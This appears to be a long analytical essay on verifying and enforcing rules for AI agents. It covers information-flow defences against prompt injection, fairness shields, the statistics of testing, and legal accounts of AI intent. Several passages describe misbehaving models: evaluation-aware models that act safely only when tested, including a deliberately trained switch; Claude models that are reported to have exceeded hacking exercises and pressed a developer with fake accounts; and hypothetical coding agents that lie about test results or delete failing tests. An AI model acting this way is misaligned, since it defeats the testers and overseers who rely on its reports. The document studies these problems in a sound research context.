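Applying such labels too broadly soon stops the agent from working, because one stranger's email taints everything that follows. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore splits the job between two models, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains. A planning model turns the user's request into a Python program without seeing any untrusted data. A quarantined model reads that data and returns values to the program, but can't call tools or change the plan. The software running the program tracks where each value came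 from and checks it before every tool call. FIDES likewise hides restricted data from its planner, which can ask an isolated model about it.

The cost is measurable on AgentDojo, the same collection of prompt-injection tests as in the previous section. These are shares of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| System and tasks | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
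| FIDES, banking | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| CaMeL, banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| TypeGuard, workplace chat | 71% | 38% |
| Randori, banking | Always on | 75.0% |

The first two rows come from Costa and colleagues, who used GPT-4o. In their tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without checks and none succeeded with checks. The other rows come from *The LLMbda Calculus* by Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), who built Randori, reran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and quoted the published results for TypeGuard. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL keeps task performance comparable, but the reruns suggest that this is true only with its policy checks off. The banking set has 16 tasks, so the margins of error on the reruns are around 20 percentage points.

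Randori does better partly because its planning model can endorse data, which means explicitly marking an untrusted value as trusted. The model does this while writing the plan, before it has read any outside data. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a certain file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without endorsement, the software blocks this attack, but it also blocks the same task when the file is genuine. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, removing endorsement reduced task completion from 75% to 62.5%.

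Newer systems try to recover from a blocked call instead of ending the task. *APPA* (2026) reports task completion rates between 64.2% and 91%, with no successful attacks in 1,320 guarded runs. In teams of agents, how much enforcement interferes with tasks also depends on how the agents are connected and which ones have the sensitive tools, according to *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026).

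Information-flow control can fully replace the confidentiality rule only if it also covers indirect influence, which the labels in FIDES do not. If the agent reads B's contract and then decides whether to contact A, the decision can reveal something even though no text from the contract reaches A. Costa and colleagues leave this gap deliberately, because closing it would mean forbidding almost any outgoing action after the agent had read something confidential.

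Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak in CaMeL. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and then changes it only if the account balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when it changes. If the balance is high, the variable stays "rich" and public, which reveals that the balance is high. The leak depends on the branch the program did not take, which belongs to a different run.

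Their own system blocks such programs. They gave a computer-checked proof that, in any program written in their language, secrets can affect public results only by affecting whether the program finishes. The theorem holds whatever the language model replies, and endorsing untrusted data doesn't weaken it. But it assumes that the developers have labelled the data correctly.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* mentions an older method that enforces the confidentiality rule precisely by running a separate copy of the program for each level of secrecy. One copy of the office agent would talk to A and never receive B's file, while another would handle B's contract. The firm would pay for two agents, and neither could do a task that needs both A's conversation and B's file.

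### Group fairness over a fixed number of decisions

Equal treatment allows a different substitute. Regulators often look at group totals over a year or a quarter instead of comparing matched applicants. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, enforce rules of this kind on a decision-maker they treat as a black box. After a fixed number of decisions, the acceptance rates of groups *a* and *b* must satisfy

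|accepted_a / applied_a − accepted_b / applied_b| ≤ κ

where κ is the largest permitted gap. All the decisions form one long trace, so a single log is enough to check the rule.

The shield receives each applicant's group and the recommended decision, and it can overrule the recommendation for a penalty. It works backwards from the last decision. An unfair final total carries an infinite penalty, and at each earlier step the shield picks the option with the lower expected penalty. It needs only four running counts, so calculating a shield for 100 decisions took about a second. The calculation uses a forecast of future applicants and recommendations, but a bad forecast only increases the penalties from interventions, and the final total is still fair.

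Without shields, the classifiers in the experiments broke the acceptance-rate rule in 44% of cases and a related rule, which compares acceptance rates only among qualified applicants, in 65%. With shields, they always met both rules. At a permitted gap of 10 percentage points, the average loss of accuracy stayed below 9% for the first rule but reached about 60% on one dataset for the second.

Decisions that are fair in each period can be unfair overall. Suppose one woman and nine men apply in the first quarter and the firm rejects them all. In the next quarter, nine women and one man apply, and it accepts them all. Men and women have equal acceptance rates within each quarter, but over the half-year the firm has accepted nine of the ten women and one of the ten men. Cano and colleagues therefore also built shields that recalculate at the start of each period from the totals so far. These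 kept acceptance rates within the limit in every test run.

Strict shields also tend to do nothing for a long time and then intervene abruptly. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, give the example of two advertisers who should each get between 40% and 60% of the advertising slots. If one has had 40 of the first 100, a strict shield must give it the next slot. Their version overrules decisions at random, more often as the imbalance grows. It keeps the running share within the limits only with high probability, but it can also make the share settle at the desired value in the long run.

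A ban on sending emails after reading a confidential file is a stricter form of the rule it replaces, but a limit on group totals is not. A firm can meet the limit while breaking the original rule that applicants who differ only in sex must get the same decision. If the totals are close to the limit, a fairness shield may accept the last applicant because she is a woman when it would have rejected an otherwise identical man.

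## Can tests of behaviour show that an agent will keep to a rule later?

If a forbidden act has to pass through a checkpoint, such as a bank connection, a firm can block it there without predicting what the agent will do. Many acts don't pass through a checkpoint. Suppose the firm sells cleaning products, and its office agent must never advise a customer to mix two products that together give off toxic gas. A filter would miss some dangerous emails, so the firm has to predict how the agent will behave. The obvious evidence is how it behaves in tests.

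### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the agent gives dangerous advice with probability *p* in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance that *n* test conversations are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and the firm tests 10,000 conversations, there is a 37% chance that none will reveal the fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who developed the RSS driving rules, prove a looser bound in which, whenever *p* is below 0.1, 1/p trials are all clean with a probability of at least e⁻², or about 14%. A tester who stops after 1/p trials will therefore quite often be unable to distinguish a faulty agent from one that never fails.

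To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the tester needs so many trials that an agent failing at that rate would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires n ≈ 3/p

To support a claim that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, the firm needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure. If the agent fails once, the firm needs about 47,000 in total, with no second failure.

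Whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how much the firm will use the agent. After *n* clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so after a clean test as long as a year's work, the agent could still send about three dangerous emails a year. To lower that limit to one a century, the test would have to be 300 times as long.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject mileage as proof that a self-driving car is safe because the testing would take too many miles. They put the human rate at one fatal accident in a million hours of driving and want cars to be a thousand times safer. That means one in a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 90 billion miles without a fatal accident. Any change to the planning software, even to a single line, might introduce a new failure, so the testing would have to start again.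 A firm that replaces the language model in its agent would have to repeat its tests for the same reason.

All these figures rest on the assumption that the test conversations are a random sample of the ones the agent will have later. That assumption fails if the firm launches a new product, if some customers try to provoke bad advice, or if the agent behaves differently because somebody is testing it.

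### Agents that respond to signs of a test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a simple example of such an agent. A simulated agent has to cross a bridge over lava. In every test layout, blue guardrails line the bridge, but in later use they are there only half the time. One agent avoids the lava whether or not it sees guardrails. Another takes the safe path when there are plenty of guardrails and a risky short cut when there are few. Each agent completed 100,000 runs in both settings:

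| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful when it sees guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The tests were long enough to measure a very low failure rate, and the measurement was correct for bridges with guardrails. A longer test of the same kind would have given the same misleading result.

Santos-Grueiro generalises the example. An evaluation regime *E* is a finite test procedure, and H_E is the set of interaction histories that testers can observe under it. A hypothesis θ describes how the agent behaves in every possible history, through a policy

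π_θ(a | h, z)

which gives the probability of action *a* after history *h* and signal *z*. The signal is anything the agent can observe that correlates with being in a test, such as the guardrails or a stock phrase in the instructions. An agent is evaluation-aware if its policy depends on such a signal. The definition doesn't require the agent to understand what a test is. It covers an agent that uses the signal to pursue some goal and one that has merely learned an accidental pattern.

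The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The testers observe only the histories in H_E.
2. The possible policies include some that depend on *z*.
3. Two hypotheses give the same behaviour throughout H_E and different behaviour elsewhere.

It follows that no test under *E* can distinguish the two hypotheses. To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of a test history as a product of the probabilities of the signal, the testers' moves and the agent's replies, averaged over the possible signals. The signal and the testers' moves have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, and by the third assumption, so do the replies. Each history therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, as does any score calculated from the histories.

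The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. If two policies agree on every case the testers check, the testers can't tell them apart, even if neither policy depends on a signal. It was already well known that finite tests leave other cases open, and Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the result follows from this and labels the theorem "illustrative". Adding the signal explains why more testing may not help. Random tests gradually fill an ordinary gap in coverage, but if every test contains the signal, more tests still won't cover the cases without it.

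A second result is more useful to testers. Let *V* be the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any set of actions, and let *I* be the information that the agent's observations carry about which of the two it is in. If tests and use are equally likely beforehand, then

V ≤ √(2I)

If the observations carry no information about whether the agent is being tested, *V* is zero and the agent's overall behaviour must be the same in tests and in use. Testers could therefore solve the problem by making tests indistinguishable from use, but for rare failures they would have to come extremely close. For this formula to guarantee that the probability of dangerous advice is at most 0.0001 higher in use than in tests, *I* would have to be no more than 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

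Santos-Grueiro also built an evaluation-aware language model by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with public weights, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to print a "refuse" label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and a "comply" label when told that it was in normal use. On new requests it printed the right label every time. But when these statements were reworded without changing their meaning, it printed the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and neither label in two-thirds of them. With reworded statements of normal use, it was right in only one of 1,440 cases.

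This shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a switch with few resources. It is weak evidence that a switch would arise by itself, because the examples taught the switch directly. The switch was also crude enough that a tester who varied the wording would have noticed a problem. A model that can recognise tests from many subtle cues is a greater concern.

### How well current models recognise tests

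Leading models can often tell tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use for *EvalDetectBench*. Twelve models read them and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the user seemed to have a real problem. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5.

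The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. Developers have released stronger models since, so today's best scores are probably higher. A score of 0.89 means that, at some cut-off, the model flags tests at least 53 percentage points more often than real conversations. A policy that used this ability could make its behaviour differ between the two by that much.

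The benchmark doesn't test whether any model does so. It measures an ability through direct questions, on the assumption that the models answer honestly. The scores also depend on the method. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, and 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations came from which model had written the replies. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from a company's own traffic.

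Signs of a test can make a model behave worse as well as better, since harmful acts in a simulation have no victims. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. These cases are poor evidence of what the same models would do with correct information about their targets.

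A later dispute shows how hard it is to interpret improved behaviour in tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, deliberately allowing it internet access and removing its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Failures this common are easy to detect without thousands of trials. But newer models behaved better, and Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test. More runs of a recognisable exercise would not settle this, because either cause would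 produce good behaviour there.

Realistic tests can help show how an agent will behave later. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and had a new model write the last reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of standard tests. The replays therefore seem to have removed most of the cues that let the model recognise a test.

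The researchers also compared their predictions with what happened after release. For GPT-5.4, they recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour in advance. Across several models, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about 10. The method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, according to The Decoder.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated a problem with this kind of evidence. A simulator that predicts one driving program's accident rate won't necessarily predict a new program's, because the new program might behave strangely and confuse other drivers in ways the simulator doesn't represent. Similarly, users may make different requests of a more capable language model. OpenAI's results across several releases reduce this worry for common behaviours but don't eliminate it.

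The method can still miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's tool calls could change real files. In a test with 120,000 records of employees using coding agents, OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools. When that model had the relevant files and records of earlier tool calls, a classifier could hardly distinguish simulated runs from real ones. An outside tester would usually lack those records. Replays of a public collection of chats gave an average error factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of OpenAI's own recent data.

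### Predicting from what an agent seems to believe

Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes nothing about how an agent behaves outside the tests. People usually predict one another's behaviour using a stronger assumption, that someone who has consistently acted on certain beliefs and goals will continue to do so. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much observers can predict about an AI system under this assumption.

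They assume that the agent acts as if it had a world model (a description of what causes what) and chose the action that this model predicted would score highest. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its world model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where the observers watched it. The observers know the circumstances, the actions and the scores, but not the world model. The assumptions don't specify how the agent works internally.

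In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. There are five equally common types of patient. Two types have blood pressure at what we can call level 1, and the other three at level 0. Among the two types at level 1, A works for one and B for both. Now every patient starts taking a second drug that sets blood pressure to level 1. The agent has never observed how the other three types respond to A or B at that level, so its world model could predict either of the following:

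| World model | Types that A helps | Types that B helps | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | B |
| Second | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | A |

Both world models fit everything the observers have seen, so they can't predict which treatment the agent will choose.

They could make a prediction if more patients had been at level 1 from the start. Let *q* be the share who were, and let *s* be the success rate of each treatment among them. The observers can rule out A if B would come out ahead even in the worst case, in which A helps every other patient and B helps none:

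q·s_B > q·s_A + (1 − q)

In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8, so the condition fails. If 90% of patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates, the two sides would be 0.9 and 0.55, and the observers could be sure that the agent would not choose A. With these success rates, they can make that prediction whenever *q* exceeds two-thirds.

Bellot and colleagues prove that a condition of this kind is exact, in that whenever it fails, at least two world models fit the data and lead to different choices. They call an agent weakly predictable if observers can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough for a safety rule if observers can rule out the forbidden action.

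Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range of world models it might have. But if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed, and nobody specifies how, observers can't rule out any action, however much they have seen before.

The same reasoning applies to tests. Suppose what changes is whether anyone is checking the agent's work, and the agent can tell. If the observers have watched it only while someone was checking, *q* is practically zero and the condition can't hold. Assuming a consistent world model therefore doesn't solve the problem of evaluation awareness, because the agent may consistently expect different results when nobody is checking.

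The bounds also depend on what the agent is trying to achieve. In the medical example, B could be worse than A by as much as 0.4 according to the agent's world model, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the agent instead pursues its own idea of health, which is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded treatment works, the guaranteed limit rises to 0.64. If nobody knows how the agent's goal relates to the recorded results, the limit is 1, the highest possible value, so observers learn nothing from it.

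*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some reason to assume that an agent has a world model. It proves that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent encodes one, at least in environments that the agent can fully observe. It does not show that the agent uses this model to plan.

### What access to the inside adds

Two agents that act the same way in tests may still carry out different computations. Santos-Grueiro points out that a tester who can record those computations may be able to tell the agents apart. For language models, evidence of these computations comes mainly from the reasoning a model writes before it answers and from its activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text.

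Written reasoning is the easier kind of evidence to use. Li and colleagues summarise earlier findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned evaluations in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed, and that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such remarks give testers reason not to take good behaviour at face value, but their absence is much less informative. Models that don't reason in writing mention evaluations less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour doesn't clearly show that they are unaware of being tested. OpenAI warns that its replay method may miss some bad behaviour if future models leave out important steps or write less readable reasoning.

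A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a feature from a model's activations. According to Li and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used probes to tell whether Llama-3.3-70B was reading a test or a real conversation. Other researchers strengthened or weakened the corresponding pattern in the activations, which changed how models behaved in safety tests.

Some made-up figures show what a good probe could contribute. Suppose 1% of agents break a rule whenever they are not in a test, and that all of them recognise every test. They pass tests as reliably as other agents, so a clean test record leaves the probability that an agent is one of them at 1%. Suppose also that a probe flags 90% of these agents and 5% of the rest. A clean probe result would reduce the probability to about 0.1%. An alarm would raise it to only 15%, so most alarms would be false, but they would give developers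 a reason to investigate.

Error rates like these are hard to establish. To train and check a probe, researchers need examples with known answers. These are easy to get for "this is a test", because researchers know where each transcript came from. For "this agent will give dangerous advice when nobody is checking", they need agents that are known to do so. They can create some, as Santos-Grueiro did with the Llama model, but a probe that detects a planted switch in behaviour may miss one that arose in another way. Sceptics can therefore reply that evidence from inside the agent is validated on behaviour, and so is no more reliable than the behavioural evidence.

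This reply is right about the error rates, but internal access can still reveal failures that testers might not have been able to produce by changing the inputs. If they weaken the pattern associated with "this is a test" and the agent starts giving dangerous advice, they have observed the failure directly and don't need to trust the probe. If the agent continues to behave well, the result is harder to interpret, because the intervention may have missed the pattern that matters. The intervention may also have damaged the model, causing failures that would never occur in use.

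None of these methods lets testers work out a language model's behaviour for every input, as the solver could for the road-toll program.

### What supported a judgement about Anthropic's models

Developers have to make such predictions before the methods are settled. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, assesses the danger that its models could cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. One of its claims is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with four arguments of different strengths:

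| Evidence | How likely it makes unnoticed misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Only some of this evidence comes from testing the models. Some of it, for example, is about how Anthropic trained them. The overall conclusion, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four arguments supports alone, so it depends on the arguments not all being wrong for the same reason. As with the car's three sensing systems, a shared cause of failure would make the combination weaker than it looks. For instance, if both the earlier and the current models recognised their tests, that could undermine the first and last arguments together. The report's listed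 limitations include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

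The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but METR says the company removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change. For an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also used outside research and its own measurements of what the model could do.

A model's limited capability is a reason to expect less harm if it breaks a rule, but it is not evidence that the model will keep the rule. This reason weakens as models become more capable, and the limits of a model's capability can be hard to establish. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's capabilities from the results alone. METR still judged, partly from past trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably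 could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

The firm with the cleaning products can't use this argument, because a model needs very little capability to recommend a dangerous mixture. The firm would have to rely on realistic tests, people checking a sample of the emails, and perhaps a ban on the agent giving any advice about mixing products.

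## Do rules against deception and harmful intent have to mention inner states?

Facts about how an agent works can help people predict whether it will keep a rule. Some rules, such as "Do not deceive" on the office manager's list, seem to need such facts even to be stated, because their wording refers to what the agent believes or wants.

Suppose the firm asks a coding agent to repair its invoicing software. The tests run automatically and write their results to a log. The agent reports "All tests passed", but three tests failed. Three different agents could have written that sentence:

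- The misreader opened the log, mistook an old set of results for the new one and concluded that everything had passed.
- The liar opened the log, registered the three failures and reported success anyway.
- The guesser never opened the log.

The manager releases the same faulty software in each case. Most people would still say that the liar lied and the misreader didn't, but they might be unsure about the guesser.

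We can identify the guesser from the record of tool calls, which contains no call that opens the log. But the misreader and the liar made the same calls, received the same text and wrote the same sentence, so their traces are identical. A rule that treats them differently has to use information from outside the trace.

### What the definitions require

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement that you believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. On this definition, a true statement can be a lie. For example, the prisoner in Sartre's story *The Wall* lies when he tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be there.

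The guesser has no view about the tests, so it hasn't lied in the traditional sense. Some philosophers use a wider definition, under which the guesser has lied because it doesn't believe its statement is true.

Philosophers also dispute whether lying requires an intention to deceive. A frightened witness may give false testimony while hoping that nobody believes it, and this looks like a lie. Without the intention, the definition would still require the speaker to believe that the statement is false. The encyclopedia quotes one definition that requires neither, which counts as lying any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information. Applying it to an agent would mean establishing the function of the agent's sentence, which depends on why the agent produces it.

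Harmful intent raises the same difficulty. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a well-known example in which Louis sets out to kill his uncle. On the way, he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was.

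Even an ordinary word for an action may apply only when the behaviour has a particular mental cause. The philosopher Ned Block points out that someone making the motions of a throw might instead be doing a dance to get ants off. Tool calls mostly avoid this problem because an action such as a deletion has a fixed format, but threatening and misleading have no fixed format.

This is a good argument that a ban on lying, as people usually mean it, refers to inner states. One could resist the same conclusion about safety rules by denying that they need to distinguish the liar from the misreader, or by finding something in behaviour that can take the place of belief.

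### Report success only if the log shows it

The firm could replace the ban on lying with a rule that the agent may report success only if the log shows it. A program can compare the report with the log and withhold it if they disagree. The table shows how this rule and some alternatives classify the three agents:

| Rule | Misreader | Liar | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not state what you believe to be false | Kept | Broken | Kept |
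| Do not state what you do not believe | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| Open the log before you report | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| Report success only if the log shows it | Broken | Broken | Broken |

Like the earlier rule about telling suppliers that a payment has gone out, the rule about the log prohibits honest mistakes and allows true statements that mislead. Punishing an honest mistake would be unfair, but the firm mainly wants to avoid releasing faulty software, and a false report from an agent that misread the log is as bad for that purpose as a lie.

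The distinction helps the firm decide what to do next. The misreader may need a clearer log, and the guesser needs a procedural step that makes it open the log. Neither remedy would help with the liar, which might also give false reports on matters that no log records. If the firm knows only that the agent broke the rule, it can't tell whether the agent is a liar.

Misleading truths are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent deletes the three failing tests, runs the rest and reports "All tests passed". The report matches the log. People do the same in conversation. In an example from the encyclopedia, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that he has been ill for a fortnight. This is true, but she went out with him last night.

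The firm can forbid the agent to delete tests, but the agent could weaken a test or mark it as optional instead. A general rule against leaving the manager with a false impression would cover all of these. It refers to the manager's beliefs rather than the agent's, and the firm can learn hers by asking. However, an honest and clear report may also leave a false impression if she reads it carelessly.

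### Objective standards in law

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes extending to AI two methods that courts use to judge people without being able to read their minds. The law can ascribe an intention to an AI program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it can measure the program's conduct against an external standard, usually reasonable care, regardless of actual intentions. RSS sets a numerical standard of this kind for driving.

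Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. Someone asks a language model to list another person's crimes, and it invents some. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a language model, since present models don't have intentions in the way people do. If the law kept this requirement for models, people could escape liability by using one. They would treat the model like a product with a defective design, and ask whether its designers took reasonable care over training data, filters, testing and warnings. A person who publishes the model's output does have intentions, so the ordinary rules would still apply to them, with some adjustments.

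The law protects honest mistakes by human speakers because people who fear lawsuits keep quiet, and public debate suffers. A program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear. One could object that companies fear lawsuits, and might make their models withhold accurate information along with the false. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts don't excuse malicious defamation just because listeners might want to hear it. This only partly answers the objection, which is about listeners losing true statements.

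Their proposal treats the misreader, the liar and the guesser alike. A manager who reads "All tests passed" will foreseeably release the software, so the law could presume that the agent intended the release. The dispute would then be about people's conduct, such as whether the developer tested for false reports and whether the firm arranged for anyone to look at the log.

Courts already apply objective standards to intent. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 case in which a man who had agreed to sell his farm claimed he was joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, of crimes that require intent. Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and has never been simply a description of someone's inner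 state. They would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, while identifiable people or companies remain responsible for it.

Under these standards, it is easier to decide who must pay than to find out what went wrong. To decide what reasonable care would have required, a court may need to know whether the false report came from a confusing log or from training that rewarded claims of success. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that the usual ways of supervising a human agent, such as monitoring and incentives, may work poorly when an AI agent makes uninterpretable decisions very quickly. Facts about how the agent works may therefore matter as evidence, even though the legal standard doesn't mention them.

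### Looking for the intention in people

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, still treats intention as central, but he means the intentions of the people who make and use AI. He argues that every machine-learning system starts from an objective that somebody chose. People then select the training data, decide where to deploy the system, give it instructions, and either correct its failures or ignore them. He wants courts to trace harm back through these five layers of decisions and to grade each person's responsibility by how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm was.

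He uses dice to explain the grading. A manufacturer who sells a die with only one face knows what it will show. The maker of a fair six-sided die chooses the possible results but not the result of any throw. If five identical throws in a row would cause damage, the maker ought to warn buyers, and a buyer who ignores the warning takes on more responsibility. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, whose weighting the developer shaped.

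For the false test report, the chain might include a developer who rewarded the agent when users were satisfied, a supplier who left out any comparison of the report with the log, and a manager who demanded a release by evening. Hilbert applies the same reasoning to the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Their operator had disabled safety controls and told them only to score well on a security test. In his view, a person who sets a goal for an agent is more responsible when the agent pursues it in unexpected ways.

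Hilbert says that the chain of human intention never breaks in current systems, but an unbroken chain is of little use if nobody can identify the people in it. Shruti Rajagopalan makes this point in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations, rivers and Hindu idols have had legal personality, and each acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace, but AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in that position.

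Another problem, which Gervais and Nay raised before Hilbert's paper appeared, is that in many deployments no individual can plausibly have intended the precise act that caused the harm. Hilbert accepts this and requires only that people's intentional choices made this category of harm foreseeable. His account then depends mostly on foreseeability, which brings it close to Ayres and Balkin's standard of reasonable care.

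The objective that people choose may also differ from the one the system ends up pursuing. In *CoinRun*, a video game, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the end, and ignored the coin when they moved it elsewhere. Hilbert treats such surprises as consequences of human decisions. That is reasonable for deciding who should compensate the victims, but it doesn't help a developer work out whether the coding agent lied or misread something.

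Hilbert concedes that victims will struggle to prove that a particular design choice inside an opaque model caused their harm. He proposes presuming a defect when the harm is of a foreseeable kind and letting the company show that it took adequate care. The company, which has access to the system, would then have to explain it. Hilbert has given expert testimony in lawsuits about social media algorithms and AI, so he isn't a neutral observer on such cases.

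### What would the agent have done otherwise?

A more ambitious approach is to try to define intention and belief by behaviour. Ward and colleagues start by asking whether an agent would still act the same way if an outcome were guaranteed. For example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also burns Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intended to get it. He would still start it if Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, so the damage to her car was a side effect.

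Let π be the agent's policy and π′ some alternative. Let U(π) be the value the agent expects from π, and let U_Y(π′) be the value it would expect from π′ if a set of outcomes *Y* stayed exactly as they are under π. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if

U(π) ≤ U_Y(π′)

and no smaller set would do. That last condition keeps side effects such as Alice's car out of *Y*.

For example, in a small war game, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it either defends or retreats. The enemy sees what the army does but not how strong it is, and wants to attack only a weak army. The army scores 2 if it avoids attack, plus 1 if it does what suits its strength, which for a weak army means retreating. The enemy's best strategy is to attack only if the army retreats, so a weak army scores 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. If the enemy were certain not to attack, retreating would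 score 3, which is at least as much as defending scores. The weak army therefore defends in order to prevent the attack.

This version of the definition still refers to what the agent values and, in general, to its own picture of what causes what. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version. Write Γ(M) for the policy that the agent adopts in environment *M*, and M_Y for the same environment with the outcomes in *Y* fixed. The agent behaviourally intends *Y* if fixing those outcomes changes what it does:

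Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_Y)

Again *Y* must contain nothing superfluous. An observer can apply this test without knowing the agent's goals.

The two versions agree if the agent always chooses a best policy, however its environment changes, and prefers π to π′ only when π is strictly better. If the agent switches from π to π′ once *Y* is fixed, then π′ must be at least as good as π in the changed environment. Fixing *Y* doesn't change the utility of π, because *Y* is fixed at the values π produces. So U(π) ≤ U_Y(π′), as the first definition requires. Conversely, if that inequality holds, such an agent will give up π once *Y* is fixed.

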